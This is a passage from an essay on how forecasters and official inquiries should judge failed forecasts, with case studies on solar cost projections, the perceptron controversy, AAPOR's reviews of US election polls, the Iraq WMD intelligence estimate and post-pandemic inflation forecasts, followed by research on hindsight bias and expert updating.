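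The limits resemble side assumptions, because a modeller can raise or lower any one of them without changing the rest of the model. When prices fall below a floor, the easy repair is to lower it, but this fits the latest price and predicts nothing new, since the next floor is as arbitrary as the last. If all the limits are removed, cheaper solar power leads the model to install more, which makes it cheaper still, and a model with perfect foresight then builds solar plants faster than anyone could in reality. The models need some limit, and nobody knows the right one, so the limits are harder to replace than an ordinary parameter. Their failure still doesn't refute the claim that costs drive adoption.

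#### "Projections" that are not forecasts

The modellers' main defence is that their outputs are scenarios or projections, not forecasts. They describe what would happen under certain conditions, such as governments adopting a particular policy. This distinction is reasonable, since nobody should blame an energy model for failing to predict an election or a subsidy.

Saying that a scenario only answers a "what if" question doesn't excuse these misses, because the answer is still a conditional forecast. Way and colleagues found that even the most optimistic scenarios from the IEA and other modellers, those with the strictest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, projected costs well above the historical trend. Actual costs also fell more than twice as fast as in the fastest of thousands of scenarios. If those scenarios exist to show policymakers what might happen, then as a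 set they failed at that purpose.

#### A rival with a record

In this dispute, a rival method forecast better. In 2010, researchers published a forecast of solar costs in 2020 that used Wright's law without the limits, and it was far more accurate than any projection the IEA or the climate modellers made at the time. A single success could be luck, but other researchers tested the method by making about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each with a stated range of error and using only data available at its starting date. The errors matched the stated ranges up to 20 years ahead.

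These tests gave the method the true amount of later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. The method also works only for technologies whose costs are already falling, which are a minority. The conventional models did better for mature fuels such as coal, oil and gas, so their failure was limited to certain technologies. In 2010 an observer could have seen that solar costs had been falling for 50 years, that they had fallen below earlier assumed floors, and that a simple rule fitted the record. That was enough reason to prefer the simple rule for solar power, though not to discard the energy models.

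The argument continued in 2022, when Way and colleagues published median forecasts for the cost of solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen) that were well below the most optimistic recent projections they had gathered from the IEA and others. For solar electricity in 2050, their 95% range was roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour if the world moves quickly away from fossil fuels. In a 2026 Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort again says that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. Two of Way's co-authors supervised the thesis, so it is not independent.

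### Neural networks, dropped and revived

The third dispute went through two reversals. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns from examples. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and output yes if the sum exceeded a threshold. It adjusted the weights after each mistake. The core claim was that networks of simple units like the perceptron could learn abilities such as recognising images.

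The early forecasts were far too optimistic. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected to have, in about a year, a perceptron that could read and write, at a cost of $100,000, and that later machines would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved strict limits on what perceptrons could do.

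#### What the proofs ruled out

The best-known limit of a perceptron is that it cannot take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answer yes when exactly one of them is 1 and no otherwise. Suppose its weights are a and b, and it answers yes when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must answer yes when only the first input is 1, so a > t, and when only the second is 1, so b > t. It must answer no when both are 0, so t is at least 0. Adding the first two conditions gives a + b > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. The perceptron therefore also answers yes when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

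A network with two layers solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit outputs 1 if the first fires and the second doesn't. So the proof refuted a side assumption, that a single layer of adjustable weights is enough, but not the core claim. Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers. They judged that this extension would probably be "sterile", but they had not proved it.

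In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train neural networks with several layers. When the final answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which weight in an earlier layer to change. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s and then faded again. In 2012 a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its designers had cheap graphics chips and a large collection of images, neither of which was available in 1969. All the leading AI systems now use neural networks.

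#### Who decided that the approach had failed

Many people came to believe that *Perceptrons* had shown neural networks to be a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this became the official history because of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach whose programs follow explicit rules. Its supporters were building institutions and winning funding, and the story that mathematics had ruled out neural networks gave them legitimacy. Researchers at the time could read the proofs in more than one way, and they rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

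Money and status therefore affected how people interpreted a miss, and Bayes' rule doesn't account for either. But Olazaran's account doesn't show that the people who left were wrong. Computers of the time were slow, and a commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that special hardware for neural networks would have been unavoidably expensive because of the silicon each connection needs. That is one reader's opinion, but it suggests that more faith in the 1970s would not have brought the success of 2012 forward by much.

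Forecasts from the rival approach, symbolic AI, were no better. Two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Both approaches would have failed if they had been judged on meeting deadlines.

In 1969 a careful observer could have known that single-layer machines were inadequate and that the promises of 1958 were worthless as forecasts. Nobody yet knew whether deeper networks would work. The sensible response was to give up the timetable and the single-layer design but keep some probability on the core claim. It is harder to say how much probability, because nobody could have known that the missing pieces would arrive, or when.

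### Comparing the disputes

People often take three signs as evidence that a framework's core claim is false: its errors keep going in the same direction, repairs to it fail on new cases, and a rival framework forecasts better. These signs don't always appear together.

| Dispute | Direction of the misses | Did the repair work on later cases? | Did the rival forecast better at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
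| Keynesian models | Inflation too low in 1973–75 and 1978–80, too high in 1983 | In part | No |
| Solar power | Costs too high for years | No, prices kept breaking the floors | Yes |
| Neural networks | Supporters expected success too early, then critics expected too little | Yes, but only after decades | No |

All three signs were present for solar power, and forecasters had clear reason to switch to the rival method for that technology. But the fault lay in the limits that modellers had added, and the idea that costs drive adoption survived. Together, the three signs show that a way of forecasting has failed, but finding the part responsible takes a separate test, such as removing the floors and forecasting again.

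The direction of the errors was the least reliable of the three signs. The two separate oil shocks of the 1970s produced two runs of errors in the same direction, but each shock was a location shift, which can make even a sound theory forecast badly. The solar power errors were different because they continued in years without any special event. Failed repairs are better evidence, but they take time to appear. A reader of the Boston papers would have had to wait five or ten years for them, and a supporter of neural networks more than forty.

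The most useful sign of a failing framework, for anyone who has to act, is a rival framework that forecasts better. Lucas and Sargent had no record of better forecasts when they asked economists to give up the Keynesian models in 1978, and symbolic AI had none when researchers left neural networks for it.

#### The trouble with known endings

Historical cases like these make almost any rule look good, because people choose them knowing how they ended. Suppose 100 frameworks have each had a bad run of forecasts, and 20 of them have a false core claim. A rule for spotting the false ones flags 16 of them, but it also flags 24 of the 80 sound ones, so 60% of the frameworks it flags are sound. A historian who studies only the 20 false ones would find that the rule worked in 80% of cases.

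The revival of neural networks misleads in the opposite way, by suggesting that supporters of a failing approach should be patient. Researchers have dropped many approaches that never returned, and few people write their histories. The success of simple trends in solar power is similarly misleading. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar power has since, but then its growth levelled off and its costs rose. Cautious forecasters would have been right about nuclear power, and anyone who extrapolated its early growth would have been badly wrong.

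The test on 50 technologies is better evidence than any of these stories, because it scores a fixed method on both successes and failures. Its sample probably still favours technologies that survived long enough to leave good records. A fair test of a rule for judging frameworks would need a similar list of disputes, drawn up while they were still open.

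## Official inquiries after shared misses

People choose historical cases because they know how the cases ended, a weakness that official inquiries can avoid. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the largest organisation of survey researchers in the United States, appointed a committee in spring 2016 to evaluate that year's election polls and another in October 2019 to evaluate the 2020 polls. Both times, it committed to the review before anyone knew whether the polls would fail.

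### The 2016 polls

The 2016 committee had 13 members, some working pollsters and others academics. They wrote their findings in the first half of 2017, and these appear in Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*. National polls had put Hillary Clinton 3.2 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2.1 points. The serious errors were in state polls. The final Marquette University poll of Wisconsin, for example, had her six points ahead, but Donald Trump won the state by 0.7.

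Some groups answer polls more readily than others, so pollsters weight the results, counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. This correction works only if the people who answer vote like the people in the same group who don't answer. The core claim that polls show roughly how people will vote depends on this side assumption.

The committee found good evidence for two explanations. The first was that many voters decided late. In Wisconsin, about 13% of voters chose in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. That is enough to move the margin by about four points, so a poll could have been right when taken and still have missed the result.

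The second was that many state pollsters had not weighted by education. College graduates answer polls more often than other people. In 2012 this did little harm because the most and least educated voters both leaned towards Barack Obama, so the extra postgraduates made up for the missing voters with little schooling. In 2016 support for Hillary Clinton rose steadily with education, so the extra graduates inflated her lead in the polls. Only 18% of the final Michigan polls weighted by education, compared with 52% of national polls.

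Two pollsters recalculated their results with weighting by education. The University of New Hampshire's 11-point lead for Hillary Clinton became a tie, and she won the state by 0.4 points. Michigan State University's 17-point lead shrank only to 10, in a state she lost by 0.2 points. That poll had done most of its interviews before mid-October, so late deciders may explain part of the remaining error. Among five online pollsters, the two that didn't weight by education did about as well as the three that did. The committee also tried to measure the effect across many polls but had too little data. The evidence that ignoring education caused the errors was therefore strong for some telephone polls and weak elsewhere.

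The committee rejected a popular third explanation, that Trump's supporters had hidden their choice from interviewers. If they had, Trump should have beaten his polls by more than Republican Senate candidates beat theirs, since few people would be embarrassed to support them. In 24 live telephone polls in closely fought states, Trump did better than the polls showed by an average of 1.4 points, and the Senate candidates by 1.3.

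### How 2020 tested the repair

Pollsters followed the advice to weight by education. AAPOR's next committee (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues) identified the weighting method for 317 of the 438 state polls published in the last two weeks before the 2020 election, and 92% of those weighted by education. If missing education weights had been the main fault in 2016, the 2020 polls should have been more accurate.

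Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022) report in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* that the 2020 polls were worse than those in 2016. National polls missed the margin by 4.5 points on average, the most in 40 years. State polls overstated Joe Biden's margin over Trump by 4.3 points, compared with 3.0 points in Hillary Clinton's favour four years earlier. The Center for Politics at the University of Virginia wrote that education weighting "did not fix the problems with 2020 polls".

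The diagnosis of 2016 may still have been right, since the 2020 polls might have missed by even more without education weights. But although weighting by education fitted the New Hampshire result perfectly in hindsight, the 2020 miss showed that it was at best an incomplete repair.

The committee then checked other explanations against patterns each should have produced.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true | What the committee found |
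|---|---|---|
| Voters decided late and chose Trump | Smaller errors close to election day, and many late deciders | About the same error in the last three days; only 5% of voters decided in the last week, which moved the national margin by less than a point |
| Trump's supporters hid their choice | Larger errors with live interviewers, and larger errors for Trump than for other Republicans | Similar errors in every type of poll; a 6.0-point error in races for senator and governor |
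| Biden's supporters said they would vote and didn't | Lower turnout among them in official voting records | Equal turnout, for example 94% of Biden's and 93% of Trump's supporters in an Arizona poll |
| Polls had too few people who vote on election day | A smaller share of such voters in polls than in the count | A close match in the 23 state polls that reported it |

The remaining explanation was that people who answered polls differed from those who did not, in ways that weighting missed. Trump had called polls fake, which may have led his strongest supporters to refuse them. But different kinds of refusal can produce the same error and need different fixes. Suppose an electorate is half Republican and half Democratic, nearly everyone votes for their own party's candidate, and the result is a tie. One poll reaches 48 Republicans for every 52 Democrats, so it shows Biden four points ahead.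 A second poll reaches equal numbers of each, but 4% of the Republicans who agree to talk plan to vote for Biden, while almost none of those who refuse do. It also shows Biden four points ahead.

The committee mainly reweighted polls to match the official result and looked at which groups had to grow. This correctly raises the Republican share from 48% to 50% in the first poll, but it also raises the share to 52% in the second, where 50% was already correct. Someone who sees only the respondents' answers cannot tell the two polls apart. The committee also considered new voters as a possible cause. In one Michigan poll they favoured Biden by 39 points, against about 18 in a rough estimate from the vote counts, but the committee could not establish how many there were or how they had voted. It concluded that identifying the cause conclusively "appears to be impossible with the available data".

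### A better year, with the same sign

*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign with the official counts. The average error on the margin was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020, and state presidential polls had their smallest error since 1944. But the polls again overstated the Democrat's margin, by 2.6 points. It was the third presidential election in a row in which they missed in that direction.

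The 2016 committee had called the direction of polling errors in any given election "tantamount to a coin flip". If that is right, polls will miss in the same direction in three straight elections one time in four, so the run is weak evidence of a lasting fault, even though it includes hundreds of polls. In the midterms, when Trump was not on the ballot, polls overstated Democrats by 0.1 points in 2018 and Republicans by 0.6 points in 2022. Pasek and colleagues say it "remains unclear" whether polling has changed for good or the error is specific to elections with Trump. The next presidential election without him should help, because only a lasting fault implies that polls will overstate Democrats again.

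It is also unclear why the 2024 polls were more accurate. Many pollsters had begun to use how people voted in 2020 to choose or weight their samples, but those who did were not consistently more accurate. Republican-affiliated firms had slightly smaller errors than others in 2024 but not in 2022, which suggests that their advantage did not come from skill. These firms tend to publish figures that favour Republicans, which makes them more accurate in years when the average poll leans towards Democrats.

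The 2024 polls also agreed closely with each other. Some observers suspected that firms were adjusting their numbers to match their competitors', but the committee's tests found no evidence of this. The committee thinks the polls agreed because many firms used the same political information for sampling and weighting. In most polls, the firms also wrongly assumed that the 2024 electorate would be distributed much like that of 2020, and they missed a rise in turnout in counties that had backed Trump.

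### Iraq's weapons

An estimate of a hidden fact can fail in the same way as a forecast. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had a larger biological weapons capability than before the 1991 Gulf War, and had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the United States invaded in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that almost all of this was wrong.

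President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why US intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traces the error to an earlier miss in the opposite direction. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and were determined not to do so again, so they started from the premise that Iraq was still hiding weapons. The commission considered this reasonable, given Iraq's record, but found that it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and they explained the lack of evidence for weapons as a sign of how well Iraq hid them.

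Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts study ten photographs of a depot. Suspicious trucks appear with probability 0.6 if Iraq has chemical weapons there and 0.4 if it doesn't, since ordinary maintenance uses the same trucks. Each photograph with trucks multiplies the odds on weapons by 1.5, and each one without trucks divides them by 1.5. If five photographs have trucks and five don't, the odds end where they started. But analysts who are sure that Iraq hides things may treat the empty photographs as uninformative. They then count only the five photographs with trucks, and a belief that should have stayed at 50% rises to 88%.

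Satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had increased. They saw more truck movements in the images and took this to mean more activity, from which they concluded that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. After the war, the agency responsible for the images concluded that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

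#### Reports that leaned on each other

The biological weapons estimate relied largely on one human source, known as "Curveball", who was lying and whom no American intelligence officer had met. Analysts often could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from several people or from one person repeating himself. The president's daily briefings made this worse, because repeated mentions of a few sources looked like agreement among many. As with correlated forecasts, the effective number of reports was much smaller than the number in the file.

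Analysts also used one estimate as evidence for another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had no great chemical programme. Then Curveball's reports arrived, and they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission used the term "layering" for building one judgment on another and leaving out the uncertainty of the first. If a first judgment is 80% likely, and a second is 80% likely provided the first is true, there is only a 64% chance that both are true, but an analyst who treats the first as settled will report 80%.

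The analysts never seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might be bluffing, so they had no rival explanation to compare with their own. The Iraq Survey Group found that he had destroyed his stockpiles after the Gulf War to get economic sanctions lifted, but kept obstructing inspectors to look strong at home and abroad. If so, he was about as likely to obstruct them without weapons as with them, and the obstruction was weak evidence that he had any.

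#### A sound process and the wrong answer

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied an earlier failure for the CIA, thinks inquiries often infer a bad process from a wrong answer. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he accepts that the analysts made significant errors, but argues that better analysis would have made their judgments less certain, not fundamentally different. He says that at several points their conclusions fit the available information better than the alternatives that turned out to be true.

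The commission came close to agreeing. It wrote that if the agencies had openly based their estimate on Iraq's past conduct, they would still have been wrong, but the estimate would have been "far more defensible". It also doubted that studying Iraqi politics would have changed the outcome, because the agencies' regional experts made similar assumptions about Saddam.

A good inquiry into a miss has to judge the stated confidence separately from the conclusion. Suppose sound analysis would have put the chance that Iraq had weapons at 70%, and the agencies in effect said 95%. Finding none was six times as likely under the first estimate (30%) as under the second (5%), so the result counts more heavily against the agencies' estimate. Careful analysts who give 70% estimates must expect to miss nearly one time in three. The commission could show that 95% was unjustified by pointing to what analysts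 knew about their sources in 2002, without relying on what the invasion found.

Jervis also warns against studying only failures, with no successes for comparison. The commission partly avoided this by including Libya, whose nuclear and chemical programmes the same agencies had assessed correctly. It credited that success largely to new ways of collecting information, which suggests that in Iraq the lack of good information mattered as much as the reasoning.

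### Inflation after the pandemic

Economists could make a similar comparison after prices rose much faster than they had expected in 2021 and 2022. In Britain, annual inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, against the Bank of England's target of 2%. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that those of other central banks and other British forecasters had worsened about as much. He thought large errors were probably inevitable given the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. But he criticised the Bank's outdated software and the shortcomings of its main model, and recommended that it publish more alternative scenarios.

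The similar errors of other forecasters are good evidence against faults unique to the Bank. If its ageing software had caused the errors, forecasters with newer software should have done better. But the errors could have come from either a common shock or a mistake in the framework the forecasters shared. Most central banks expected inflation to return to target fairly soon because it had done so for decades, and they would all have missed together if that belief was wrong.

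In *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (2023), the economists Christoffer Koch and Diaa Noureldin of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked for signs of such a common mistake in the IMF's own forecasts for many countries. Part of their study covered errors in forecasting core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, so expensive oil and gas could not directly explain them. For the 2021 errors, they pointed to a faster than expected recovery in demand, the strain it put on supply chains, a shift in consumer spending from services to goods, and a shortage of workers. They also found that the IMF had revised its forecasts too slowly as new information arrived.

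Koch and Noureldin found that, among advanced economies, the IMF's later errors on core inflation tended to be larger where governments had announced larger spending packages in 2020. Forecasters already knew about these packages, unlike the war that began in 2022, and if they had used that information properly, their errors should have been unrelated to the packages' size. This points to a fault in how forecasters estimated the effect of spending on inflation, which re-running the forecasts with the true energy prices would not fix. Koch and Noureldin caution that the result depends on a few large economies, so it is a reason to check the models but doesn't prove them wrong.

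### Access, mandate and the right to say "not established"

All these reviewers could compare the original forecasts with the outcome, so they did not have to rely on forecasters' memories. They also needed a final result. On 5 November 2020, two days after the vote, AAPOR (2020) warned against judging the polls while officials were still counting millions of ballots. The early returns made the polls look worse than the final count did.

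Getting the data behind the forecasts was harder. The 2016 committee contacted 46 polling organisations, and half replied. Firms using automated telephone calls did much of the polling in Wisconsin and Michigan, but none supplied interview records, so the committee could not examine their errors directly. In 2024, 24 of the 86 organisations that AAPOR approached shared such records. The firms that cooperate are probably more careful than those that don't, so the shared data makes the field look better than it is and may hide the worst mistakes.

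Reviewers also need to be free to blame whatever failed. AAPOR commissioned all three inquiries into polling, and each included pollsters, but nothing in their instructions prevented them from blaming the framework. The 2020 committee suspected that Republicans who answer polls differ from those who refuse. That would be a serious problem for the framework, because weighting by party cannot correct for the difference. But the committees mostly compared polls with other polls. To learn whether polls are still the best guide to an election, they would also have had to compare them with forecasts made without polls.

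The WMD Commission was free to criticise the intelligence agencies, and it called them "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. But it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so it could not give a full account of the failure. It found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's judgment, though it said analysts worked in a setting that did not encourage doubt.

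Inquiries into the same failure are not independent of each other. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee had already blamed a presumption that Iraq was hiding weapons. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, observed that the commission's evaluation of the evidence largely repeated the Senate committee's work. A third review, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), came from former senior intelligence officers working under contract for the head of the intelligence agencies. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviews would be.

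Reviewers are under pressure to name a cause, because people want something to fix. The 2016 committee named education as a cause, and pollsters corrected for it within four years. The 2020 committee had similar evidence for party membership, since reweighting by it made the polls match the result, but declined to name it because other explanations fitted equally well. Pollsters can still respond to an unexplained error by widening their margins. In 2020, Trump's share of the vote fell outside the published margin of error in 44% of the state polls that gave one.

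## Experiments on how people judge their own failed forecasts

Members of an official inquiry usually know how events turned out before they read the forecasts. Experiments show that this knowledge distorts people's judgment even when they have no stake in the answer. Forecasters who review their own misses also have a reputation to protect.

### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students to read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible endings. He didn't tell one group how the conflict ended. He told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened, and asked them to ignore it. The uninformed students gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Every group that was told an ending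 rated it as more likely than the uninformed students did, an effect called hindsight bias.

Later research suggests hindsight bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and the probability people gave it. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The two results agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

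FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiments. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. Hindsight bias is probably real, given the number of other studies that support it, but it is too small to explain every case where a reviewer judges a forecast foolish.

A related error is to judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they had been told everything the decision-maker knew. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

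Students in those experiments had no reason to use the result, because they could see all the information behind the decision. Someone who cannot see a forecaster's reasoning can reasonably treat a miss as evidence, though weak evidence if there is only one. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses, and recommends scoring many such judgments together. Suppose the general gave a 70% chance of winning, and a sceptic thinks the chance was 50%. One defeat is only 1.7 times as likely if the sceptic is right (0.5/0.3). Ten defeats in 20 separate battles with the same forecast are 5.7 times as likely.

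### How far experts moved after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from 284 of them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) places the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them.

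Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule said they should, given the probabilities they had stated earlier. According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, hedgehogs moved 19% of the required distance after a failed forecast, and foxes moved 59%. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% and foxes 60%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

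Updating more after hits than after misses distorts confidence more than updating slowly does. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory and sees an outcome that had a probability of 0.2 under that theory and 0.6 under a rival. Confidence should fall to 57%. A hedgehog who moves 19% of the way stops at 76%, and a fox who moves 59% of the way stops at 67%. The next outcome favours the theory as strongly as the first favoured the rival, so confidence should return to 80%. The fox ends at 78%, but the hedgehog ends at 87%. A second miss and hit would take the hedgehog to 92%, although the evidence as a whole would still favour neither theory.

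These figures depend on the probabilities that experts stated, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts were answering a survey with little at stake. Many answers may have been rough guesses that they did not feel bound by. Few experts considered, without prompting, how likely an outcome would be if their own view were wrong, although Bayes' rule requires that probability.

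Tschoegl and Armstrong partly defend stubbornness. People who use forecasts want to know the range of plausible outcomes, and a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus stops providing that. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average. This is a good reason to include hedgehogs in a group, but it gives a hedgehog no reason to trust their own forecast, since the hedgehogs' average was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs.

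### Excuses that could be true

In the 1980s, American liberals were sure that President Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes how both sides explained away their wrong predictions after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed. Tetlock recorded seven kinds of defence, and hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did.

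Any of the seven may be true in a particular case. If one is, the forecaster should have been able to state it before the outcome, ideally in writing, and accepting it should change their later forecasts in a way that could hurt their score. The table applies both conditions.

| Defence | What the forecaster should have said beforehand | What it should cost later |
|---|---|---|
| The test was unfair, or its conditions were not met | "This holds only if the chips arrive" | Forecasts whose conditions were met must hold up |
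| An outside shock intervened | A probability for shocks of that size | Wider ranges, since another shock may come |
| It almost happened | A measure of how close counts as close | Narrow successes lose credit, and rivals get the same allowance |
| Only the timing was off | A spread of probability over several dates | A new date, and a worse score if that passes too |
| Nobody can predict such things | Probabilities close to the historical average | No more confident forecasts, and no credit for old hits |
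| It was the right mistake to make | Which error would do more harm, stated separately from the probability | Users should stop treating the number as a plain probability |
| It was bad luck | A real probability for what happened | Such outcomes must occur about as often as stated |

Tetlock's experts often failed to meet these conditions. They commonly said that their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none made the same allowance for rivals. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, hedgehogs caught up with foxes only if the credit was implausibly large. Some hedgehogs argued that long-run trends would prove them right, but their ideologies differed so much that the same future could do so for only a few of them.

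A defence that would fit any result is worthless. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* includes a remark by Galen, a doctor in ancient Rome, that everyone who drinks a certain treatment recovers except those who die, so it "fails only in incurable cases".

### Moving too far

Forecasters can also overreact by treating a striking event as proof that they were wrong, even though their own probability distribution had allowed for it. American intelligence agencies overreacted in a similar way after underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

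How far a forecaster should revise an estimate of the trend after a miss depends on how much of the stated spread came from doubt about the trend and how much from luck. Suppose a forecast has a median of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Doubt about the trend contributes a standard deviation of 6 and the year's luck contributes 8, which combine to 10 because 36 + 64 = 100. The outcome is 55, and under the forecast a result at least that high had about a 1 in 15 chance. The estimate of the trend should rise by 36% of the 15-point gap, to 45.4, because doubt about the trend accounts for 36% of the variance.

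A forecaster who jumps to 55 for the next year has an expected squared error of 179, compared with 116 for making no change and 87 for the right adjustment, so overreacting is worse here than ignoring the miss. If the two numbers were swapped, with doubt about the trend at 8 and luck at 6, ignoring the miss would be worse. Forecasters should therefore state how much of their range comes from doubt about the trend and how much from luck.

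### Evidence on remedies

A debrief is a structured discussion in which people go over a recent event and plan improvements. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that the average person after a debrief did better than about 75% of people without one (d = 0.67). *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found a d of 0.79. It also found that reviews worked better with an objective record of what happened, such as a recording, and that highly structured reviews did better in the military but not in health care.

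These effects are large, but the studies measured outcomes such as simulator scores and ratings of work, not the accuracy of forecasts. A pilot can try again the same afternoon, while someone who forecasts AI three years ahead may not learn until the next decade whether a correction helped. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also exclude any review whose main purpose is to evaluate or punish, since people who fear the consequences become defensive and share less. A post-mortem that decides who keeps their funding may therefore teach its participants little. It seems better to score forecasters separately from the discussion of what went wrong.

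Pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a plan or forecast has already failed and explain why, have weaker support. The nearest evidence in Tetlock's work is an exercise in which experts split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios. Their probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total was 1.58 on average and 2.09 for foxes. Foxes then scaled their numbers back to 1, but their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. Imagining failures can help a group find a cause it has overlooked, but the group shouldn't raise the probability of every cause it imagines.

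Agreeing with an opponent on what would count as a failure prevents both sides from changing the rules later. Archie Cochrane, a British doctor, ran a trial that compared hospital heart units with care at home. He showed other doctors false early figures in which home care had slightly more deaths, and they demanded that he stop the trial as unethical. He then told them he had swapped the figures, and they did not demand that he close the hospital units. The anecdote, which Slate Star Codex also quotes, shows why the rule should come before the result, but no controlled study in this literature tests whether such agreements improve forecasts. Opponents may also refuse to make them. The economist Robin Hanson complained in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) that two critics of Tetlock's study showed no interest in helping to design a better one.

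The opponent should believe the opposing view. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite experiments in which people who argued for their own beliefs got others to consider opposing arguments more than an assigned devil's advocate did. They also warn that experts who simply meet to discuss a forecast become more confident but not more accurate.

Outside reviewers have no reputation to protect, but they can still show hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students showed it despite having no stake in the Gurkha war, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham conclude that the bias comes mainly from how people process information, not from what they want to believe. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, think the judges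 probably overestimated what the group could have known. Appeal judges later overturned most of the convictions. Outside reviewers would be more useful if they first read the forecast and its reasons without knowing the outcome, which is possible for obscure questions but not for famous ones.

### A post-mortem in seven steps

Suppose a group of forecasters made eight forecasts a year ago, four about exam scores, two about chip shipments and two about how many firms use AI. They were 80% confident in their framework.

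1. Freeze the original forecast. Before any discussion, the group collects the exact questions, probabilities, reasons and dates. Research on hindsight bias supports this step, and Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

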